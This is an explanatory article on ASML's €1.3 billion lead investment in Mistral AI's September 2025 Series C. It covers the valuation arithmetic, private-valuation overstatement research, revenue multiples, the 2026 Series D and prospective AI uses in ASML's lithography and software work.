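# Mistral AI's €1.7 billion Series C led by ASML

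## The two companies and the agreement of September 2025

On 9 September 2025 Mistral AI, a French developer of artificial intelligence models, announced a €1.7 billion investment that valued it at €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of machines that print computer chips, led the deal, investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral. The same day the two firms announced a long-term agreement to collaborate on AI for ASML's machines and engineers. The valuation made Mistral the most valuable AI company in Europe, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder*.

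Mistral's Series C was a funding round, which is a sale of new shares, usually by a company not listed on a stock exchange. The company creates the shares, agrees a price with a group of investors and keeps the proceeds. Existing shareholders normally receive no money and keep the same number of shares, in a company that now has more shares and more cash. The first round with professional investors is called the seed round and later rounds take letters, so the Series C was Mistral's fourth. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms and usually invests the most, and the other investors join on those terms. The €11.7 billion valuation is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. ASML's 11% stake is "fully diluted", meaning that it is a share of a total that includes shares Mistral may still have to issue, such as those promised to employees under options.

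### Mistral before the round

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had known each other since their student days, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Lample, the chief science officer, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. Lample had led the development of LLaMA there with Lacroix, according to Lightspeed's *Building With Mistral* (2023). LLaMA is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code.

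Few people had built such systems at the time. Antoine Moyroud, a partner at the American venture capital firm Lightspeed, estimated in The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023) that 80 to 100 people worldwide had the founders' level of experience. That scarcity helps explain why Lightspeed led a €105 million seed round in June 2023, the largest Europe had seen. Mistral had no product, and its first employee had started eight days earlier, by the dates in Mistral AI's own history.

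The political argument for Mistral dates from the company's founding. Bpifrance, the French state-backed investment bank, bought shares in that first round. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, told the press that Europe should not let foreign companies capture all the value of AI. The lead investor, however, was from California. Mistral raised two more rounds within a year.

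| Round | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | €240 million | Lightspeed |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Series B | June 2024 | about €600 million, including debt | €5.8 billion | General Catalyst and DST Global |

Latham & Watkins, which advised investors in both rounds, is the source for the terms of the Series A (*Latham Advises General Catalyst*, 2023) and for the valuation and lead investors of the Series B (*Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z*, 2024). It puts the Series B at €595 million, slightly below the €600 million given by Mistral's own law firm, Orrick (2025). Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* splits the total into €468 million for shares and €132 million of debt, which Mistral has to repay and which gives lenders no stake in the company.

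Altogether Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion before September 2025. ASML's contribution to the Series C was larger than that on its own.

By mid-2025 Mistral gave some of its models away and charged for others. The free ones are open-weight models. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it produces useful text. When they publish the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and adapt it, as The Decoder explained in its coverage of Mistral. Mistral often calls these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because the download includes the finished model but not its training data.

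Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), which announced a model that works through problems step by step, illustrates the split. Mistral released a small version with 24 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It kept the weights of the stronger version, Magistral Medium, private and offered access through its own services and cloud providers such as Amazon. On the test Mistral reported, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students, the paid version was only slightly ahead, scoring 73.6% against 70.7% for the free one. The gap widened when each model answered 64 times and its most common answer counted, with scores of 90% and 83.3%.

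Besides a better score, customers could buy control over where the model ran. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Medium is the new large* that customers could install Mistral Medium 3, a proprietary model from May 2025, on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. A company with valuable secrets could therefore use the model without sending its documents to Mistral.

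Mistral also offered a chat assistant, Le Chat, which resembles OpenAI's ChatGPT and which individuals could use free or by subscription. Mistral AI's *Introducing Le Chat Enterprise* (2025) describes a version for large organisations that searches their internal files and can run on their own servers. Mistral's engineers would also tailor models to a client's task, and this custom work was the offering closest to what ASML wanted.

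### ASML and its cash

ASML has been making lithography machines since 1984. Lithography is printing with light, and ASML describes the machine as essentially a projection system. Light passes through a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern on the chip. Optics shrink the image and focus it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer. Other equipment develops the pattern and etches it into the material underneath. The wafer then gets a fresh coating and returns for the next layer. A complete chip takes a hundred or more of these cycles, and a wafer can spend up to six months in the factory, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

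How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest printable structure. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that accounts for improvements in the optics and the printing process. Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures therefore allow smaller transistors, so chipmakers can fit more on a chip.

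Most layers of a chip do not need the finest detail, and ASML's deep ultraviolet machines print the majority of them, using light with wavelengths between 193 and 365 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). For the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips, manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, which has a much shorter wavelength. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It also sells equipment that measures the printed wafers and looks for defects, and software that uses those measurements to correct the next exposure. ASML is therefore partly a software company, which helps explain its interest in Mistral.

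ASML's customers are chip manufacturers. Heise's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which together make much of the world's advanced processors and memory. ASML recorded sales of only 327 lithography systems in 2025, 48 of them EUV.

ASML's sales in 2025 came to €32.7 billion, 15.6% more than the year before, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after spending on buildings, equipment and intangible assets, was €11.0 billion. The Mistral shares cost €1,302.2 million, a little under an eighth of that. ASML also returned €8.5 billion to its shareholders during the year and still finished with €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than it had at the start.

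Those totals were not yet available when ASML signed the agreement in September. Its latest full-year accounts, for 2024, showed sales of €28.3 billion, free cash flow of €9.1 billion and €12.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. ASML could comfortably afford the shares on either set of figures.

Much of this cash came from the AI boom. ASML attributes its growth in 2025 largely to chipmakers adding capacity for AI processors and memory. Through the Mistral deal, ASML invested some of that money in a developer of AI models.

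### What the companies announced

On Sunday 7 September, two days before the official announcement, Reuters' *ASML Becomes Mistral AI’s Top Shareholder After Leading Latest Funding Round* (2025) correctly reported the size of the round and of ASML's part in it, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two details of that report have since caused confusion. The sources expected ASML to get a seat on Mistral's board, and NL Times' *ASML to become top shareholder in French startup Mistral AI* (2025) repeated this the next day, but ASML received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which ASML describes as an advisory role. Reuters also listed a valuation of $11.7 billion. The resemblance to €11.7 billion is almost certainly a coincidence of exchange rates, since $11.7 billion was then worth about €10 billion, the value of Mistral before the new money.

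The deal has two parts, a collaboration agreement and a purchase of shares. In its press release, ASML (2025) first described the collaboration, in which the companies would "explore the use of AI models" across ASML's products and in its research, development and operations. The release gives no budget, end date or list of products for the collaboration. It does give precise terms for the share purchase, in which ASML, as lead investor, would pay €1.3 billion for approximately 11 percent of Mistral. ASML presented the investment as a way to support Mistral's development and strengthen the partnership.

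ASML's part left about €400 million for everyone else. The text of Mistral's announcement, in Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), names seven other participants:

- DST Global, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Index Ventures and Lightspeed, which are all investment firms
- Bpifrance
- Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips

DST Global had already co-led Mistral's Series B, although the wording of that text could suggest it was a new investor. FCC Singapore's *Mistral AI Raises 1.7B€ to Accelerate Technological Progress with AI*, a summary from Mistral, lists all seven as existing investors. ASML was therefore the only new investor on the list, and it provided about three quarters of the money.

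The two companies explained the deal differently. Mistral said the capital would fund frontier AI research and that it would continue developing custom systems for difficult engineering and industrial problems. It also said the round "reaffirms the company's independence", a slightly awkward claim given that the round brought in a new shareholder with 11%. Mensch stressed the industrial connection, describing the two firms in École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025) as technology leaders in the same value chain, since ASML's machines print the chips on which companies like Mistral train and run their models.

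ASML talked mainly about its customers. It expected AI to help it bring products to market faster and improve the performance of its lithography systems. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, later wrote in the annual report that ASML could not get the benefits of AI without outside partners, and that it had begun looking for candidates when generative AI arrived. He singled out Mistral's language model for its ability to support coding, and he thought Mistral's teams understood how ASML's engineers work. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, an analyst at the Dutch bank ING, said on the day of the announcement that developing AI products with a partner was probably easier for ASML than doing it in house.

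These are good reasons to work with Mistral, but they don't fully explain why ASML bought shares, since companies often license software without investing in the supplier. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, came closest to explaining the investment when he said that the partnership "goes beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship" and that he believed the collaboration would also raise Mistral's value. One reading is that ASML expected its engineering problems and expertise to make Mistral a better company, and wanted a share of the gain. Investors call a company in this position a strategic investor, meaning that it buys shares partly to benefit its own business as well as for a financial return.

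A third motive was reported from the beginning. Reuters' sources described the investment as a move to strengthen European technological sovereignty, roughly the ability to develop and run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. ASML's press release does not mention sovereignty. Reporters noted that ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, was French and that the company had recently taken on Bruno Le Maire, a former French finance minister, as an adviser. These connections are suggestive, but they aren't evidence that politics drove the decision, and ASML's own public explanation is commercial.

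Accounts of the Series C published in 2026, including ASML's annual report, refer to this same September 2025 announcement. The dates are easy to mix up because Mistral announced its next round, the Series D, on 8 September 2026, one day short of a year later. Samsung Electronics, an ASML customer, led the Series D, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026). Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives the new valuation as more than €21 billion.

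## How the valuation and ASML's 11% are worked out

The announced figures are enough to reconstruct most of the Series C. Subtracting the new cash from the post-money valuation gives the pre-money valuation, the value that Mistral and its investors put on the company just before the round:

Pre-money valuation = €11.7 billion − €1.7 billion = €10.0 billion

An investor's percentage is its payment divided by the post-money valuation:

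ASML's share = €1.3 billion / €11.7 billion = 11.1%

This agrees with the "approximately 11 percent" that ASML announced. The divisor is €11.7 billion because the company ASML partly owns now includes the money ASML invested. Dividing by €10.0 billion would give 13%, which is too high. Investors in the round received 14.5% of Mistral in total (€1.7 billion / €11.7 billion), including 3.4% for the €0.4 billion that came from investors other than ASML.

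Neither company announced how many shares Mistral has, but any number gives the same percentages. Suppose there were 100 million before the round. At a pre-money valuation of €10.0 billion, each was worth €100, so €1.7 billion bought 17 million new shares, 13 million of them for ASML. That brought the total to 117 million. Someone who held 10 million shares owned 10% of Mistral before the round and 8.5% after it, a fall called dilution. At the round's price, those shares were still worth €1 billion, because the company had gained €1.7 billion in cash.

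ASML's percentage is also fully diluted, so the 117 million would include options that employees had not yet turned into shares. If there were 7 million of these options, ASML would hold 13 million of the 110 million existing shares, or 11.8%, and its stake would fall to 11.1% once employees had used them all. The announced figure is therefore the lowest ASML's stake could reach unless Mistral created or promised more shares.

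### How much Mistral's value had risen

Fifteen months earlier, the Series B had valued Mistral at €5.8 billion post-money, according to Latham & Watkins. The company's valuation therefore doubled between the two rounds (€11.7 billion / €5.8 billion = 2.0). Of the €5.9 billion increase, €1.7 billion was the cash raised in the Series C, and the other €4.2 billion was a gain for existing shareholders.

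For those owners the relevant comparison is between the value of the existing shares after the Series B and the value of the same shares before the Series C:

€10.0 billion / €5.8 billion = 1.7

In the example with 100 million shares, the price went from €58 to €100, or about 1.7 times the earlier price. That figure is right only if Mistral issued no other shares between the Series B and the Series C. Growing start-ups usually issue some, mostly to set aside options for new employees. If Mistral had added 5 million of the 100 million shares after the Series B, the earlier price would have been about €61, and the new price 1.6 times that.

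The arithmetic also assumes that all the money bought new shares. Some funding rounds include a secondary sale, in which founders, employees or early investors sell shares they already own and keep the proceeds. The companies' announcements suggest that the money went to new shares. ASML said it was investing to support Mistral's development, and Mistral said in the announcement published by Caisse des Dépôts that the money would fuel its scientific research. Neither statement rules out a small secondary sale, and ASML's percentage doesn't show whether there was one, since €1.3 billion buys 11.1% at that price whoever the seller is. If €200 million had gone to existing shareholders, Mistral would have received €1.5 billion and its pre-money valuation would have been €10.2 billion.

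### Why a private valuation can be too high

Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation is the price per share that investors agreed to pay for 14.5% of the company, multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new. Nobody offered to buy the whole company for that amount. The same multiplication gives a listed company's market value. It works there because most listed companies have one main kind of share, so each share has the same price.

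Start-ups usually have several kinds of shares. Founders and employees hold common shares, which carry no special protection. Investors generally receive preferred shares. If someone buys the company or it closes down, preferred shareholders can either take their money back first or convert to common shares and take their percentage. They convert in a good outcome and do as well as everyone else, but they do better than common shareholders in a bad one because they are repaid first.

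For example, suppose a start-up with 90 million common shares sells 10 million preferred shares at €10 each. It raises €100 million, and its post-money valuation is €1 billion. It is equally likely to sell itself later for €1.5 billion or €50 million.

| | Sale at €1.5 billion | Sale at €50 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new preferred share | €15 | €5 | €10 |
| Each old common share | €15 | €0 | €7.50 |
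| Whole company | €1.5 billion | €50 million | €775 million |

The new investors paid a fair price, since their shares are worth €10 on average. But the old shares are worth only €7.50, because in the bad outcome the new investors take everything. The whole company is worth €775 million, so the €1 billion valuation overstates its value by 29%.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017), Gornall and Strebulaev measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each share class from the companies' certificates of incorporation, which are legal filings. The average company had eight share classes.

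Their method is a more elaborate version of the example. Instead of two outcomes, they let the company's value wander at random, with the high volatility typical of start-ups, until it goes public, finds a buyer or closes. At every possible ending they divide the proceeds according to the contracts, with each class converting its shares whenever that pays better. For the plainest kind of preferred share, when the company finds a buyer or closes, the investor receives

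the larger of (I / P) × X and min(I, X)

where I is the amount invested, P the post-money valuation and X the final value of the company. The first term is the investor's percentage after converting, and the second is its money back, or whatever is left if that is less. Gornall and Strebulaev then look for the company value today at which the average payout, discounted for the time investors have to wait, equals what the newest investors actually paid.

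Their standard case is a company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation, after an earlier round of $50 million, with ordinary money-back rights for investors in both rounds. In the model, the company's fair value is $771 million, so the $1 billion valuation is 30% too high. They then changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the standard case | Overstatement of the company's value |
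|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| No unissued employee options in the share count | 23% |
| New investors rank ahead of earlier investors | 36% |
| New investors get twice their money back first | 94% |
| New investors get their money back and also a percentage of the rest, without a cap | 53% |
| Guarantee of at least their money back if the company goes public | 56% |
| Guarantee of a 25% return if the company goes public | 75% |
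| New investors put in $400 million | 14% |
| New investors put in $10 million | 44% |

Guarantees for a stock market listing make such a large difference because preferred shares normally convert automatically into common shares when a company goes public, and their holders lose the right to be repaid first. The options matter because a fully diluted count includes shares set aside for future employees, and planning to issue more shares does not make a company more valuable.

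The payments company Square shows how large the gap can be. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, and multiplying that price by 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. Square had promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a stock market listing, ahead of all other shareholders. Gornall and Strebulaev put the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share and had to give those investors extra shares worth $93 million.

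All 135 companies were worth less than their reported valuations. In the published version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) put the average overstatement at 48%, with 14 companies valued at more than double their fair value. In a late draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) also reported that 30% of the companies had ranked their newest investors ahead of everyone else and 15% had guaranteed them a return in a listing. Common shares were overvalued by 56% on average, and 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction.

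How far this applies to Mistral depends on terms that neither it nor ASML announced: the price per share, the number of employee options, and whether the Series C investors get their money back first, rank ahead of earlier investors, or have any guarantee in a listing. As a rough illustration, dividing €11.7 billion by 1.3, the figure for Gornall and Strebulaev's standard case, gives €9.0 billion. With the same ordinary rights as in that case, the gap between the two valuations would probably be smaller for Mistral, because the Series C was a larger part of the company than the standard case's new round and earlier investors also owned more, but special guarantees could make the gap much larger.

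The comparison is limited because the sample is American and predates the AI boom, and the model requires an assumption about how volatile a start-up's value is. That assumption makes little difference, since in the standard case the overstatement stays between 26% and 31% over a wide range of volatilities. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid exactly what their shares were worth, which is a more serious problem in Mistral's case. ASML also wanted help with its machines, and a company in that position might reasonably pay more than a purely financial investor would.

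Some evidence suggests that the price ASML paid was not arbitrary. According to Cafetech's *Mistral, dernier espoir européen dans l'IA*, Mistral had long been in advanced talks with MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, before it chose ASML, and the round raised more than the $1 billion Mistral had first sought. Seven other investors also invested at the announced valuation. But DST Global had co-led the Series B, and Mistral's announcement describes the other six as existing investors. Funds commonly revalue their older holdings at the price of the latest round, so a high price also made these investors' own results look better, and their participation only weakly supports the valuation.

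### The price compared with revenue

Investors often compare a young software company's valuation with its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force at a given moment. The French start-up news site Maddyness reports that Mistral put this figure at €300 million in September 2025. Cafetech gives the same amount and describes it as about ten times the level at the end of 2024. The valuation was therefore 39 times annual recurring revenue (€11.7 billion / €0.3 billion).

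Other figures from the same period give different multiples. Mistral told the news agency AFP that its client contracts were worth €350 million a year, which would give a multiple of 33. The news site BeBeez reported contracts worth more than €1.4 billion, but that is the total Mistral had signed since its launch, so dividing the valuation by it would give far too low a multiple.

Actual sales were lower. Some time before the round, the Financial Times reported that Mistral had probably passed $100 million in annual sales, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*. That was about €85 million at the September 2025 exchange rate, so the €11.7 billion valuation was almost 140 times annual sales. For a company growing this fast, past sales understate the business an investor is buying. Annual recurring revenue can overstate it,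 because it counts a full year of income from customers who may have only just signed and may leave.

Later figures give some reason to be careful with the €300 million. In February 2026 Mensch put annualised revenue at more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this was the previous month's sales multiplied by 12. But €300 million was about $350 million in September, so revenue would have grown by only about 15% in five months, after growing tenfold in the nine months before. The September figure may have included contracts that customers had signed but weren't yet paying for in full, which would explain the slow growth. If so, the valuation was more than 39 times the money actually coming in.

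Based on published figures, Mistral's valuation relative to its revenue was in line with those of its much larger American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic. AFP reports the two rivals' valuations at the time, and Cafetech reports their annualised revenue.

| September 2025 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 billion (under discussion) | $12 billion | 42 |
| Mistral | €11.7 billion | €300 million | 39 |
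| Anthropic | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |

The differences between these multiples are too small to mean much. OpenAI's valuation came from talks about letting employees sell shares, not from a completed funding round, and the companies may have counted revenue differently. Still, judging by the table, ASML doesn't appear to have paid an unusually high price by market standards. Comparing AI developers with one another can't show whether the whole market was too expensive.

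### The Series D and the value of ASML's shares

On 8 September 2026, Mistral announced its Series D of €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) had relayed a Bloomberg report in June of talks about the same amount at a slightly lower valuation. Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm, describes the Series D as the largest equity round by a European technology company.

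Samsung Electronics led the round, and it had two co-leads. One was the Scaleup Europe Fund, a vehicle of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up and the investment firm EQT manages. The other was PSG Equity, an investment firm that already owned Mistral shares. Advent, BlackRock's funds and accounts, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested for the first time. ASML bought more shares, and so did all seven of the other investors that Mistral had named in the Series C. Mistral AI lists nine more existing shareholders in the round:

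- the banks Belfius and BNP Paribas
- the investment firms Carmignac, Eurazeo, Headline, Hillspire and Korelya Capital
- Phoenix Court's Solar fund
- Salesforce Ventures, which belongs to the American software company Salesforce

Mistral did not announce how much each investor paid. Telecompaper's *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round* mentions summer rumours that Samsung was in talks to invest about €1 billion. If Samsung invested that much, it received about 4.8% of Mistral, roughly half of ASML's percentage.

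Revenue had grown as well. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, said the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. The new valuation was 24 times that target. This multiple isn't comparable with the 39 times of the year before, because it uses revenue that Mistral had yet to reach. Based on the $400 million of February, the multiple would be about 60. The real figure for September 2026 was presumably in between.

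The target has been stated in two ways. In January Mensch said that Mistral should exceed one billion "in revenue by the end of the year", as Maddyness quoted him, while Bergqvist spoke of annual recurring revenue. The difference is considerable, because a company whose annualised revenue climbs steadily from $400 million to $1 billion over twelve months takes in only about $700 million during that time.

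Landauro and Howcroft put Mistral's two main American competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, at $852 billion and $965 billion. OpenAI's valuation was about 36 times Mistral's in September 2025 and 35 times a year later, so the two had risen at nearly the same rate. ASML's investment had gained value, but Mistral's valuation had risen much more slowly than Anthropic's, which went from 13 times Mistral's to almost 40 times over the same period.

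To see what ASML gained, the calculation is the same as for the Series C. Taking the valuation as exactly €21 billion, the pre-money valuation was €18 billion, and the new investors' money bought 14.3% of the company. Existing shares therefore rose by a factor of

€18 billion / €11.7 billion = 1.54

which puts the shares that ASML bought for €1.3 billion at about €2.0 billion. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) makes the same correction, pointing out that the headline valuation rose by about 80% but existing shares by only about 54%. That was close to the earlier pace. The 1.7-fold rise between the Series B and the Series C took fifteen months, which also works out at about 54% a year.

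ASML's percentage fell in the meantime, since its original shares were now part of a larger total:

11.1% × (€18 billion / €21 billion) = 9.5%

9.5% of €21 billion is again €2.0 billion. This excludes the shares ASML bought in the Series D. Each €100 million invested in that round would have added about half a percentage point to its stake, and ASML would have needed to invest about €330 million, or 11.1% of the round, to keep its original percentage.

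These results assume that Mistral issued no other shares between September 2025 and September 2026, which may not be true. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes PSG Equity as a backer since the Series C, but Mistral did not name PSG among the investors when it announced that round. PSG may have been an unnamed participant, or it may have joined later. If it joined later by buying new shares, ASML's percentage had already fallen slightly before the Series D. Buying shares from an existing holder would not have changed ASML's percentage.

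A secondary sale would have the opposite effect. FW.MEDIA notes that Mistral did not specify whether any of the €3 billion went to existing shareholders. If €500 million did, Mistral would have issued fewer new shares, and ASML's original holding would be 9.8% of the company instead of 9.5%.

The €2.0 billion is a paper value, calculated by applying the Series D share price to ASML's Series C shares, a step that Gornall and Strebulaev warn about. ASML's accounts may show a different amount. ASML bought the newest shares in 2025, with whatever protection came with them, but a year later Samsung and its partners held the newest ones. If their contracts entitle them to repayment before earlier investors, ASML's shares are worth somewhat less than the Series D price implies.

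## What AI can do for ASML's machines and engineers

The collaboration ASML announced covers its products, research and development, and operations, which include building machines and keeping them running in customers' factories. ASML already used AI in all three areas. It had developed most of that technology itself, according to DutchNews' *ASML confirms €1.3 billion investment in French AI firm* (2025).

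A month after the deal, ASML's software chief, Wei Li, presented a timeline of the company's AI work in *Unlocking the next wave of accelerated innovation by AI* (Li, 2025). It dates ASML's first AI models for correcting masks to 2018, its use of AI to predict maintenance to 2019 and its customer support chatbot to 2024. By 2025, 2,500 engineers also had GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant. The Mistral partnership is the latest entry in the timeline. ASML often describes the older work and the joint work together, so it takes some care to tell which results involve Mistral.

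### Printing the right shape

A chip design specifies exact shapes, but a lithography machine can't reproduce them exactly. Light spreads out as it passes the fine details of a mask, and chemical effects in the wafer's coating blur the image further, so corners come out rounded and lines too short. ASML compares this to drawing a fine line with a broad watercolour brush. Computational lithography simulates the whole process to find machine settings and mask shapes that cancel the distortion. Engineers call the mask changes optical proximity correction.

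Suppose a design needs a line 100 nanometres long, and the simulation predicts that it will print at 90. The software makes the line 10 nanometres longer (40 on the mask itself, which is four times larger) and simulates again. The line now prints at 97, because the printed line grows by less than the added length, so the software adds a little more. But the line now ends closer to its neighbour, and the light forming one shape affects the other. If the two merge on the wafer, the chip has a short circuit. The software therefore has to move the neighbour's edge too and simulate again. An advanced mask has billions of edges, so each simulation has to be fast as well as accurate.

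ASML brought in machine learning for its speed. Maxwell's equations describe exactly how light behaves at the mask, but Li estimates that solving them is about a million times too slow for a full chip. ASML instead trains a small model on simulated examples, and it gives nearly the same answer. Other steps need more or less machine learning, depending on how well engineers can describe the physics.

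| Step | Kind of model | Parameters fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Making the mask | Simple formula for small effects | about 1 to 10 |
| Light at the mask | Physics combined with machine learning | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Projection through the optics | Physics only | none |
| Reaction of the wafer's coating | Machine learning guided by physics | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Mistral's reasoning model Magistral Small has 24 billion parameters, millions of times more than any of these. The extra size helps it handle language and code, but a language model would be a poor replacement here because the task is to predict the position of an edge to a fraction of a nanometre and give the same answer every time.

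It could still help with the recipe, the set of instructions that controls how the correction software changes a mask. ASML's customers develop these recipes while preparing a new chip for production. In an account of a talk at a Paris AI conference, ASML (2026) reported that it was working with Mistral to improve the quality of recipes and reach a solution sooner, but gave no technical details. One plausible arrangement is that a generative model proposes a recipe, the existing physics simulator tests whether the resulting mask is good enough, and the model revises the recipe in response to the errors.

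### Measuring wafers and correcting small errors

After printing a layer, chipmakers check whether the pattern is out of line with the layer underneath (an overlay error) and whether its features are too wide or too narrow. ASML combines both problems in a single measure, edge placement error, which is the difference between where an edge should be and where it is.

The measurements then feed into the next exposure. If a layer lands two nanometres too far to the right, the machine can print the following wafers two nanometres further left. In practice the error varies across the wafer and the measurements are noisy. Li describes one model that separates the real pattern of errors from the noise, and another that finds the best correction the machine's moving parts can make. Machine learning helps because the number of adjustable parts and the amount of data have grown quickly.

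The machine has to correct some errors before anyone can measure them on a wafer, including those caused by heat. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so a wafer 300 millimetres across grows by about 0.8 nanometres when it warms by a thousandth of a degree. The layers of an advanced chip have to line up to within a few nanometres, so this growth uses up part of the margin.

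ASML has struggled with temperature for decades. Raaijmakers' *A glimpse of the temperature struggles in ASML’s EUV overlay project* describes a meeting in the 2000s about a fault in Zerodur, a glass that ASML bought because temperature hardly affects it. An employee of Zeiss, ASML's optics supplier, traced the problem to the climate control in the warehouse where the glass was stored.

Masks heat up too, because they absorb some of the light, and the heat stretches the pattern on them. *Our business strategy*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, describes using AI to predict how to compensate for this heating. The predictions can draw on data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (the parts that move or adjust the machine). In University of Groningen's *ASML takes a share in Mistral* (2025), Ming Cao, a professor of networks and robotics, also mentioned temperature as a setting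 that AI could help ASML get right.

Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, had this kind of control in mind when he explained the deal to the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. Each machine produces about a terabyte of data a day, he said, and ASML's existing software and machine-learning models limited what it could do with the data and how quickly it could adjust the machine. The Hacker News user molf posted an English translation of the interview in *ASML CEO*.

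A language model is badly suited to adjusting a machine while it prints, because it produces its answer piece by piece and may answer the same question differently the next time. A small numerical model that turns sensor readings directly into corrections is faster and easier to test. Mistral's engineers could help ASML build such models, but the work would differ from building the language models Mistral is known for.

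Inspection is a better fit for large AI models because it involves images. ASML's electron-beam machines search for individual defects among millions of printed shapes. An electron beam shows much finer detail than light but takes longer to cover a wafer. To speed up inspection, ASML has built a machine with 25 beams, the first of which works ten times faster than a single-beam one. Software can also save time by cleaning up images from quick scans and by choosing which parts of the wafer to scan, so that the machine skips places where defects are unlikely. ASML lists inspection as another area in which it works with Mistral.

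### Do the images matter more than the text?

In *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy*, published two weeks after the deal, G. Dan Hutcheson (2025), an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, thought that images were the main reason for it. ASML had bought Brion, which makes computational lithography software, in 2006, and Hermes Microvision, which makes electron-beam inspection machines, in 2016. Hutcheson argued that both businesses now need models based on attention, a technique that lets a model weigh how each part of its input relates to the others. Large language models use attention too, but he specifically wanted vision-language models, which handle pictures as well as text. He expected these, together with models that generate images, to fully automate computational lithography.

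The technical case for part of this is good. Masks and wafer scans are images. Whether an edge prints correctly depends on the shapes around it, and attention can capture that sort of relationship. A vision-language model could also connect a picture of a defect with an engineer's written description of what caused a similar one.

Full automation is harder to believe in. An image generator learns to imitate its training examples, but a mask can look like a good one and still print a short circuit. Someone would still have to run the physical simulation to check for such faults. Hutcheson gives no test results. ASML's own explanation was different, and in October 2025 Dassen, the chief financial officer, was already stressing Mistral's strength in coding, according to the transcript published by ASML (2025).

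The later work supports Hutcheson more than Dassen's explanation would suggest, since mask correction and electron-beam inspection, the specialities of Brion and Hermes Microvision, both became joint projects. But ASML hasn't said what type of model either project uses, so they may also rely mainly on Mistral's text models.

### Writing the machines' software

Dassen pointed out that the precision and speed of ASML's machines increasingly depend on software, although people tend to see the machines as hardware. A language model can therefore improve a machine without running on it, by helping engineers write better control code, which they test as usual and then install. The finished program does the same thing every time, even though the model that helped write it is unpredictable.

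Better software can also earn money quickly. In an interview on ASML's second-quarter 2026 results (ASML, 2026), Dassen said that many of the upgrades ASML sells for existing machines are now mainly software. These take little machine time to install, so customers get the extra output almost immediately. Upgrades and services together brought in €2.8 billion that quarter.

Writing this code is slow because many pieces have to work together. Li counts seven product platforms and more than 250,000 unique parts, with teams developing physics, hardware and software at the same time. Engineers turn a list of requirements into a detailed design, write and test the code, then combine it with everyone else's.

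ASML was already using Copilot throughout that process. It tried the assistant with 300 engineers in 2024 before extending it to 2,500. Li's examples include explaining unfamiliar code, translating it between programming languages, interpreting long error logs, and writing tests for individual parts of a program. If a program confuses micrometres with nanometres and the model writes a test by reading that program, the test may contain the same mistake and pass. A useful test has to be based on the original requirements.

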